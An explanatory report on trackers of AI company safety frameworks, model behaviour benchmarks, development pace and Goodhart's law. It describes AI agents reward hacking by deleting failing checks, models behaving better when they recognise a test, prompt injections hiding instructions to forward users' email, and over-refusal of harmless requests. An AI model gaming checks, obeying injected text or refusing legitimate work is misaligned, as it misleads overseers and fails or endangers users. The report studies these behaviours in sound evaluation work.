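Zach Stein-Perlman alone ran AI Lab Watch, which recorded what companies were doing to prevent catastrophic risks. According to a notice on the site, he was no longer maintaining it as of September 2025, though he might return or hand it over. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update of his other site, which examined companies' safety claims, to the same month. The institute still uses his list of safety research and adds newer work to it. A discontinued tracker can still inform readers, but managers no longer have to worry about how the next edition will rate their company. SaferAI, by contrast, updated its ratings of safety frameworks in July 2026.

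Some trackers are much simpler than those that grade companies. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, for example, recorded whether companies had published the safety frameworks they promised at the 2024 summit. It is unclear whether anyone still updates it. Seven of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index signed the Seoul commitments, and two of those seven, Mistral and Z.ai, still had not published a framework by the summer of 2026.

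The Midas Project, another nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs changes to companies' policies, including unannounced ones. The site was online in September 2026, when *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cited it as the closest thing to a systematic record of such changes. The paper builds on that record-keeping to measure the changes.

### Counting the changes that companies leave out

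Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to collect every public version of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one. The collection has 43 versions and nine related documents. It also includes each developer's own account of its changes, which might be a list, an announcement or a redline (a marked-up copy that shows every edit).

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and classified 710 commitments as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new. A commitment is any statement that the developer will or may do something. A change counts as material, rather than just rewording, if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may", for example, is a material change.

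For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of it. If the account identified the change and its direction, the change was announced. If the account mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to it, the change was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

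lenient rate = silent / all material changes

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partially announced 31 and made 27 silently. The strict rate of silent changes, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is 67 per cent (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which leaves them out, is 31 per cent (27 of 86).

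Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and their silent revision rate was 64 per cent on the strict definition and 30 per cent on the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so it has no silent revision rate, even though it told readers the least.

Some of the omitted changes are important. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside testing, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned this. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had been AI that substantially speeds up research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The company changed this to a substantial speed-up from "historical rates", which is much harder to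 check, but its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

Redlines solve most of this problem because they show every edit, though readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes them. It did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, the move to version 3.0. Long prose accounts of revisions were not much better than short ones. Accounts that listed more separate changes tended to leave less out, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

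### Whether the frameworks are getting weaker

Zhu found that 75 per cent of material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Zhu counted changes that went both ways as weakenings, and the figure falls to 70 per cent without them. The 75 per cent also excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of everything the developers changed made their frameworks weaker. Counting the new commitments as improvements lowers the share to about 48 per cent, but this may overstate the improvement, because a new commitment may be trivial or may replace a better one.

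More troublingly, developers were silent about 70 per cent of weakenings on the strict definition, against 52 per cent of strengthenings, and the gap went the same way in seven of the eight revisions. A statistical test suggests that a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022), but the test treats the changes as independent when they come from only eight revisions, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Zhu does not accuse anyone of concealment, and developers may simply prefer to describe the new features they are proud of.

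The main limitation is that Zhu alone designed the study, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes, and no second human checked the results. Anthropic's Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and the later checks all used Claude models too. This is a little uncomfortable because Anthropic is one of the companies under study, though Zhu has published the data so others can repeat the work. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments and mostly agreed with Zhu about which changes were material and in what direction. They agreed much less about which changes were announced, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

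Nearly all of that disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. The lenient rate of 30 per cent is therefore more reliable than the strict rate of 64 per cent. Both also depend on how finely the text is divided. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. Nobody has made the same measurement for other kinds of corporate policy, so we can't tell whether AI developers are unusually bad at announcing changes.

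### Weaker pause pledges and fuller frameworks

The best-known weakening concerns pledges to pause, which are promises to stop developing or releasing a model if it becomes too dangerous for the available safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned theirs. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what others did, but it now promises only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind may now consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. At least two of the companies disclosed their changes. Anthropic explained its decision at length, and OpenAI included the new clause in its list of changes.

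Competition appears to be the main reason for these revisions. The argument is that if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the public faces much the same danger and the careful developer loses its influence over what happens next. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. But none of them has defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide, and if every company waits for the others, none will stop. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had also undermined the other companies' frameworks.

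Developers also have a legitimate reason to want some flexibility. They wrote the early frameworks for models that did not yet exist, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretionary wording may be pragmatic when the science is so uncertain. This is a good argument for changing how a company tests its models, but a much weaker one for making safeguards depend on what rivals do.

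The new wording may be more honest. If a company would never have stopped while its rivals continued, dropping its old pledge changed nothing in practice. If it would have stopped, the public has lost something important. The documents don't show which is true, so a tracker that scores them will record the same loss either way.

Other changes strengthened companies' safety frameworks, and Meta's is the clearest example. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the AI Safety Index after publishing a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks and how they might lead to harm. Zhu counted 57 new commitments in that revision, 13 stronger ones, and 11 that Meta weakened, removed or moved. But Meta also backed away from its pause commitments, and reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Google DeepMind has also extended its framework to cover manipulation by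 AI, models that pursue unintended goals, and the risks of using models inside the company.

A company's safety framework can therefore become more detailed while its most demanding commitment gets weaker. Adding a page on how the company thinks about risk is much easier than stopping work on a model that rivals are also building, but a scoring system with dozens of criteria may give more credit for the page.

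### Why neither trend shows what the trackers caused

Neither the weaker pledges nor Meta's new framework proves whether trackers work. The same trackers cover all the leading developers, so there is no unrated group of similar companies to compare them with, like the Wisconsin hospitals that received no report. Without the trackers, the pledges might have become even weaker, and Meta might have written its new framework anyway.

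There are plenty of possible explanations for companies' changes besides the trackers. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and the United States, and that Meta's attitude to the risks changed after a leadership reshuffle. Competition is an obvious cause of the weaker pledges. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the White House commitments, because they could look for evidence that a company had done what it promised but could not tell whether it would have done so without promising. xAI's behaviour suggests that trackers put limited pressure on at least some companies. It had answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but ignored it in 2026, when its grade was already a D.

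The best evidence that a tracker changed anything comes from Stanford's transparency index. For its second edition, in 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and 14 did. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies set up internal processes to produce these reports and disclosed information that they had not made public before. The eight developers scored in both of the first two editions gained 19 points on average, although OpenAI gained only one. This is the index team's own account of its success, but the causal claim is plausible because the companies wrote the reports at the team's request. However, the improvement was in disclosure, which is what the index scores and is probably easier to change than how a company handles a dangerous model.

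Even this effect may not have spread across the industry. After the 2025 edition, Stanford University concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, not on industry-wide incentives, which public rankings are supposed to provide. The index may have had more influence through legislators, since companies can't ignore a law as easily as a survey. Its team reports that the EU's transparency requirements for AI models drew on the first edition.

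A better test would use the specific improvements that Stelling and colleagues suggested to each developer on 65 criteria. Researchers could check whether the next versions of the frameworks improved more on those criteria than on commitments that no tracker scores. Hibbard and colleagues made a similar comparison in Wisconsin when they looked at areas of care that the public report left out. If only the scored commitments improved, the trackers would be a likely cause, although the companies might be revising their frameworks just to raise their scores. Zhu's collection of old and new versions already contains much of the text needed for such a study.

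## Trackers of model behaviour and of the pace of development

A company's safety policies reveal little about how its models behave when someone attacks them or leaves them to work alone, so testers have to run the models to find out. On 1 December 2026, two companies launched public trackers based on such tests. Gray Swan, which searches AI models for weaknesses, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Artificial Analysis, which compares models for people choosing between them, introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). Indicators of the pace of development come mainly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and from the developers themselves.

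### Counting how often a model cheats

Gray Swan's tracker has 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests that the company runs on different models. They cover nine areas of risk, from biological weapons and loss of control to bias and data protection. Some measure whether a model's safeguards work when people ask for help with chemical or biological weapons. Others measure how much a model flatters its users, or whether it uses dark patterns, which are tricks that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, also mentions tests for ideological bias and for generating too much text.

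The reward hacking benchmark tests agents, which are models that can carry out a series of actions on their own. Suppose an agent has to repair a program until it passes a set of checks. It can find the fault, or it can delete the checks that fail. If it deletes them in four runs out of ten, its cheating rate in this invented scenario is 40 per cent. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and publishes the mean:

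published rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₅) / 25

where each r is the share of runs in one scenario in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate | Same rate as cheating in every run of this many scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 2.0 |
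| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 15.7 |

The order at the top could easily depend on one scenario. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8 per cent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Opus 5.5 would score about 4 per cent if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others. Adding a 26th scenario in which Astra always cheated and Opus never did would reverse their order.

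The gap between top and bottom is much too large for that. Even if every scenario were all or nothing, which would make the average as unstable as possible, the margin of error on the score for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be about 19 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.628 × 0.372 / 25) ≈ 0.19

Twenty-five scenarios are therefore enough to establish that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks like these. But they don't show how often either model would cheat in an office, because they aren't a random sample of real work, and running the same scenarios more often wouldn't change that. They can also miss rare situations in which a model would cheat. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, a model that behaved perfectly in all 25 might still cheat in about one kind of task in nine (0.89^25 ≈ 0.05). A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than it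 does at work.

CheatBench, a rival benchmark run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, but with rather different results. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate in October 2026, at 11 per cent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. Gemini and DeepSeek were at 75 per cent and Grok at 78 per cent. Opus cheats much less than Grok on both benchmarks, but the results for OpenAI seem to conflict. With Muse Spark in second place, any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least 39 per cent of the time, whereas four OpenAI models did better than Opus on Gray Swan's test. Some of the four were newer, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do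 your own work" can sometimes limit cheating, so small differences in how testers word a task may affect the results considerably.

### How many attempts an attacker gets

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads. A web page might contain invisible instructions to forward the user's email to a stranger. The tracker gives the probability that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. UA.News reports that the best result was 2.3 per cent, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, and the worst was 94.3 per cent, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

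These figures depend heavily on the number 15. If each attack worked independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent, a model that 17 per cent of single attacks succeeded against would be breached at least once in 15 attempts about 94 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one attack would succeed 38 per cent of the time in ten attempts and 99 per cent of the time in a hundred. The actual figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

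A developer could truthfully advertise any of those three rates, but the rate for one attempt would badly mislead a company whose agent reads thousands of emails a week. The gap between the rates has since narrowed for the best models. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent for 15 attempts, on a version of the benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The tracker now uses version 2.0 of the benchmark, so these figures cannot safely be compared with those from December.

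Results also depend on the kind of attack. Cisco, which sells security products, compared attacks that used a single message with attacks that unfolded over a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that 2.7 per cent of single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, compared with 24.7 per cent of conversational ones. Most of the 15 models did worse in conversation, but Amazon's Nova Micro did better, with 30.9 per cent of conversational attacks succeeding and 64.9 per cent of single-message ones. The models did not rank consistently across the two kinds of attack, so testing only one kind could lead to choosing the wrong model. Gray Swan uses both in its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse.

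Open models broadly fare worst on prompt injection, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, have the highest reward hacking rates. The headline finding in the press was simply that open models fare worst, and Whitehead (2026) includes it in the full title of *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google DeepMind made both the model most likely to reward hack and the model least vulnerable to prompt injection, so it makes little sense to ask which company's models are safest without specifying the risk.

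### Gray Swan's independence

Gray Swan says it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions, and it publishes an independence policy. It also earns money from testing and protecting AI systems, and its customers include frontier developers. One of its founders, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A 2026 paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues analysed one of Gray Swan's public prompt-injection competitions. Of the paper's 31 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta and nine for Gray Swan.

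Nvidia is even closer to the tracker, since it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks jointly with Gray Swan. The results show no sign of favourable treatment. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last on prompt injection and was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November competition. However, a partner can also influence a tracker by helping to decide what it measures.

None of this is evidence that Gray Swan has skewed a result, and it would be hard to build good tests without talking to the companies that make the models. But readers need to know whether anyone at a rated company has seen the private test items, and how Gray Swan handles its own products. On 2 December it added a prompt injection result for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is the name of Gray Swan's line of hardened models, so Gray Swan now appears to be rating a product it sells.

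The tracker's coverage is also uneven. It has reports on 78 models but reward hacking rates for only 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, while Gemini 4 Neon has eight. Gray Swan promises to publish every result, but it still chooses which tests to run on which models.

### A score for refusing the right requests

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index measures only whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers similar harmless ones. It combines five evaluations. FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA are adapted from public tests. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether a model still refuses when a request uses common tricks for getting around refusals.

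FORTRESS shows why the index needs both kinds of request. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes more than 1,010 prompts written by experts on subjects such as terrorism, fraud and weapons of mass destruction, each paired with a harmless prompt. A panel of AI models judges the answers using a separate checklist for each prompt. *FORTRESS* (2025) reported these results for models that are now old:

| Model | Average risk score (0–100) | Harmless requests refused |
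|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06% |

The safest model on this measure also refused the most legitimate requests. Artificial Analysis combines the rates of refusing harmful requests and answering legitimate ones into a weighted mean, and gives refusals more weight because it considers the harms grave. This seems reasonable for nerve agents, but a hospital that wants a chatbot to discuss overdoses with its nurses might prefer the opposite weighting, and would do better to look at the two rates separately.

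The launch version covers attacks on computers, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgment, and privacy because the right answer depends on context. It plans to add these later, along with deception, flattery, non-consensual sexual imagery and malicious tool calls (harmful commands that an agent gives to other software).

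The omission of tool calls is awkward because Artificial Analysis introduces the index by citing recent incidents in which models pursued their goals persistently, with harmful side effects. A test of refusals hardly measures that problem, since an agent can refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still break into a server to get a better score.

Artificial Analysis developed the index's list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and with support from two dozen other organisations, including Scale AI and Gray Swan. The list's five broad areas closely match the five "general risks" in Gray Swan's tracker. The two trackers are therefore less independent than their simultaneous launch might suggest, and if both overlook a danger, it may be because the same people drew up the list.

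### Closed models with filters and open models without

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' online services, which may include filters that block dangerous requests before or after the model processes them. It runs open models on its own computers without such filters. It does this to imitate a motivated wrongdoer, who has to get past the filters of a closed service but can download an open model and run it with none.

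Two identical models might each refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests. If one developer keeps its model closed and adds a filter that catches 15 of the remaining 20, its refusal rate rises to 95 per cent, while the open model's stays at 80 per cent. A criminal can obtain more from the open model, but the 15-point gap doesn't measure how well either developer trained its model. The gap may also mislead a bank that plans to run the open model behind its own filter, because an equally good filter would raise that model's rate to 95 per cent too.

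Such filters can make a large difference. In an Anthropic test of agents that use a web browser, described by The Space Lab, 3.7 per cent of prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards. None succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic switched on safeguards that inspect what the model reads and review risky actions. Developers can also adjust a filter quickly without renaming the model, so a closed model's score may go out of date even if the model stays the same.

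The fairest comparison would give each open model two scores, one without a filter and one with a standard filter that anyone can install. Closed models are harder to compare because outsiders can't remove the developer's filters, though governments sometimes can. The UK's AI Security Institute recently tested OpenAI models without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the service around it, so readers can see part of the filters' effect.

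### METR's time horizon

Pace is harder to put into a percentage. METR's solution is to measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR assembles tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then runs the model on them and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified notation:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

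Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is exactly one half. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may finish in a fraction of that time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

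The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled about every 196 days if the series began in 2019, every 131 days if it began in 2023 and every 89 days if it began in 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, which requires models to succeed 80 per cent of the time. The evidence for exponential growth is much stronger than the evidence for any particular forecast.

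By May 2026 the models had outgrown the tasks. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set. The formula shows why. With k = 1, models with horizons of 16 and 32 hours would have these chances of success:

| Time a skilled person needs | 16-hour horizon | 32-hour horizon |
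|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 89% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 67% |

On a dozen 16-hour tasks, the weaker model would complete six on average and the stronger one eight. Luck could easily produce that difference, even though the stronger model's time horizon is twice as long. Longer tasks would separate them better, but a task that takes a specialist two weeks is expensive to write and to time, and if horizons double every four months, it would not stay difficult for long. METR did not regard its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust either, partly because it is hard to decide how to score runs in which a model cheats.

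The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that scores on a fixed benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve, because the easy and hard questions are closer in difficulty than the test's designers think. The AI Security Institute saw this happen with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. The institute expected no model released in 2026 to break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The success rate no longer distinguishes the newest models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost about $168, less than its predecessor needed on both measures. A tracker could keep reporting those two figures after the success rate reaches 100 per cent.

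### Developers' measurements of their own acceleration

METR measures what models can do in tests. Developers know how much of their own research the models do, which is more direct evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure this share. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

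"Leads" refers to a level on Anthropic's scale of automation, AL4, at which Claude leads the work under human supervision. It does not mean that Claude ran a quarter of the company's research unattended, that research became a quarter faster, or that people now lead a quarter less of it. If the index counted pieces of work, and Claude added 35 small experiments to the 100 that people were already leading, Claude's share would be 35 / 135, or 26 per cent, although people would still be leading as much as before. To interpret the share, readers need to know how Anthropic divides and weights the work, and whether the results were good.

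Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. These models may rate a Claude model too generously, or their standards may change when Anthropic replaces them with a newer version. These effects probably don't fully explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent, but they might explain a move from 26 to 30. Anthropic's incentives are also unclear. Mowshowitz notes that the company was going public in November 2026, and the same figure may impress investors and alarm regulators.

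OpenAI uses milestones instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. That figure matters as much as the milestone, because a system that often needs human help saves much less time than one that doesn't. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

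In November OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework, according to a statement quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI defined High in April 2025 as an effect comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not reach the threshold. A threshold is less informative than a percentage, but a developer can attach consequences to it, and OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards and internal security for these models.

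An index of how much research models lead could rise for years without showing whether they choose worthwhile questions. Anthropic also has a benchmark called TASTE, which measures taste in AI safety research. Mowshowitz reports that when testers remove a shortcut, scores have been falling over time, and some OpenAI models now do worse than chance. He suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the answers.

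### Who measures, who can check, and who could use the result

| Indicator | Who measures | Who can check | A decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking rate | Gray Swan | Outsiders can download the chart data but can't see the test items | Whether to let an agent work without someone reviewing the results |
| Prompt injection rate | Gray Swan | As above, though others can run similar attacks | Whether an agent may read email from strangers |
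| Safety Index | Artificial Analysis | Anyone can run the original public tests, but closed services may change | Which model to put in a public chatbot |
| Time horizon | METR | Researchers can re-analyse published results but can't repeat the private tasks | How soon safeguards for longer autonomous work must be ready |
| R&D Automation Index | Anthropic, using Claude | Only people with access to Anthropic's internal records | Whether development is outrunning supervision |
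| "High" self-improvement threshold | OpenAI | Only people with access to OpenAI's tests and internal use | Which safeguards to require before release |

A buyer who distrusts Gray Swan can hire another tester, and can usually reverse a wrong choice of chatbot. But a government that wants to know whether AI research is accelerating dangerously has to rely on figures that developers produce about themselves. Outside evaluators working within the companies could improve on this by rating a random sample of the work that the models rated, without seeing the models' ratings. By November 2026 OpenAI had admitted some evaluators, whom Mowshowitz describes as "somewhat embedded". Their usefulness will depend on whether they can choose the sample and publish results that OpenAI dislikes.

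## How a measure comes apart from its goal

Economists and computer scientists have worked out specific versions of Goodhart's law that make it easier to predict which indicators will fail and how badly. The popular version applies equally to all indicators, so it is little help in choosing between them.

### Four ways to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

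In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Similarly, if a developer tests 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest refusal rate, that version is probably safer than average but not as safe as its score suggests. This effect occurs even when nobody cheats, and Manheim and Garrabrant think it is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

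In the extremal variant, the indicator works over the usual range and fails outside it. Suppose AI companies must publish how many safety incidents they record each year. Among companies that report between 10 and 50, those with fewer may well be safer, but a company that reports none has probably stopped looking for them. Training a model can cause the same problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high reward early in training usually reflects a good answer, but further training can push the model towards unfamiliar answers that score well without being good.

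The causal variant occurs when someone changes the indicator without changing what made it informative. Careful companies may write long safety frameworks because they have more procedures to describe. If a regulator demands 60 pages, careless companies will write 60 pages too, without adding procedures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from chatbots. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot then gives longer answers that are no better.

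In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. A developer might want a permissive model because users like it, but need to pass a public refusal test. It could train dozens of versions and release the most permissive one that passes. The developer would then have used the test to find a model whose result badly misrepresents its behavior. Rewards can also create more of the problem they are meant to solve. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A tracker that gave credit for every flaw fixed before release would similarly reward developers for careless early versions.

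| Variant | Would more testing of the same kind help? | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Yes, because luck averages out | The test is short, or the winner came from many candidates |
| Extremal | Only if it covers extreme scores | Scores lie outside the range that anyone has checked |
| Causal | No, because it shows only that two things go together | A company can change the indicator directly |
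| Adversarial | Not much, and it may give the other side more practice | Someone who gains from a high score can influence it |

### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Let G be a model's true safety and M its measured score, with M = G + noise. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the expected safety of a model with score m is

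expected G = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a model that scores 3 has an expected safety of only 1.5. With both variances equal to 1, about one model in sixty would score that high.

The score is still useful, because a model that scores 3 has about a 69 per cent chance of being safer than one that scores 2. That is better than chance, but hardly enough to justify a headline calling it safer. Averaging four independent runs would cut the variance of the noise to a quarter and raise the expected safety of a model that scores 3 to 2.4. But averaging removes only the noise that differs between runs, so it won't fix badly chosen questions.

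Unequal testing can put models in the wrong order. A model that scores 3 on one run has an expected safety of 1.5, which is lower than the 1.6 expected for a model that averages 2 over four runs. A tracker that tests some models much more than others should adjust the scores or at least publish their margins of error.

The errors may also depend on how safe the model is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse this case. If cov is the covariance between G and the error, which is negative when less safe models get more flattering errors, the formula becomes

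expected G = m × (var(G) + cov) / (var(G) + var(error) + 2 × cov)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true safety varies more than the error does, which guarantees that a higher score implies higher expected safety. Without that assumption, a higher score can imply lower expected safety. For example, if true safety (G) has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, then a score of 3 implies an expected safety of −0.75, which is below average. This could happen if the least safe companies inflated their scores the most, and the tracker would then tend to rank less safe companies above safer ones.

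### When choosing the highest scores backfires

Very large errors are rare under a normal distribution but more common under some others. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, or how quickly the probability falls as errors get larger. With an exponential tail, the probability falls by a constant proportion for each extra point. A power law has a thicker tail, so very large errors remain a serious possibility. In the cases below, the error is independent of the goal.

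| True goal | Error | What happens as selection on the score gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving, but by less than the score |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal improves and then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to where it would be without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide to the goal |
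| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Further selection eventually harms the goal |

A simplified example shows why rare, large errors matter so much. Suppose 1,000 models have true safety levels spread evenly between 0 and 100. The test measures 990 of them perfectly, but the other ten, which are as safe as the rest on average, get full marks because of a flaw in the test.

| Models chosen by score | Average true safety |
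|---|---|
| Top 500 | 75 |
| Top 100 | 91 |
| Top 20 | 75 |
| Top 10 | 50 |

Choosing the top 100 works very well because only ten of them are cheats, but choosing the top ten is no better than choosing at random because all ten are cheats. A buyer who wants only the very best model therefore runs a greater risk than one who just wants to avoid the worst.

A score can correlate closely with its goal overall and still be a poor guide among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that if the errors have thick tails and the correlation between score and goal is 0.99, choosing fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. With normally distributed errors and the same correlation, by their rough rule, the score would remain a good guide among the models chosen until the selection narrowed to about one in 50 billion.

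They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. Their measure underestimated how addictive the content was, but its correlation with the true goal was still 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the system, the one that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They rightly call this result suggestive rather than compelling, since they invented both the user and the system.

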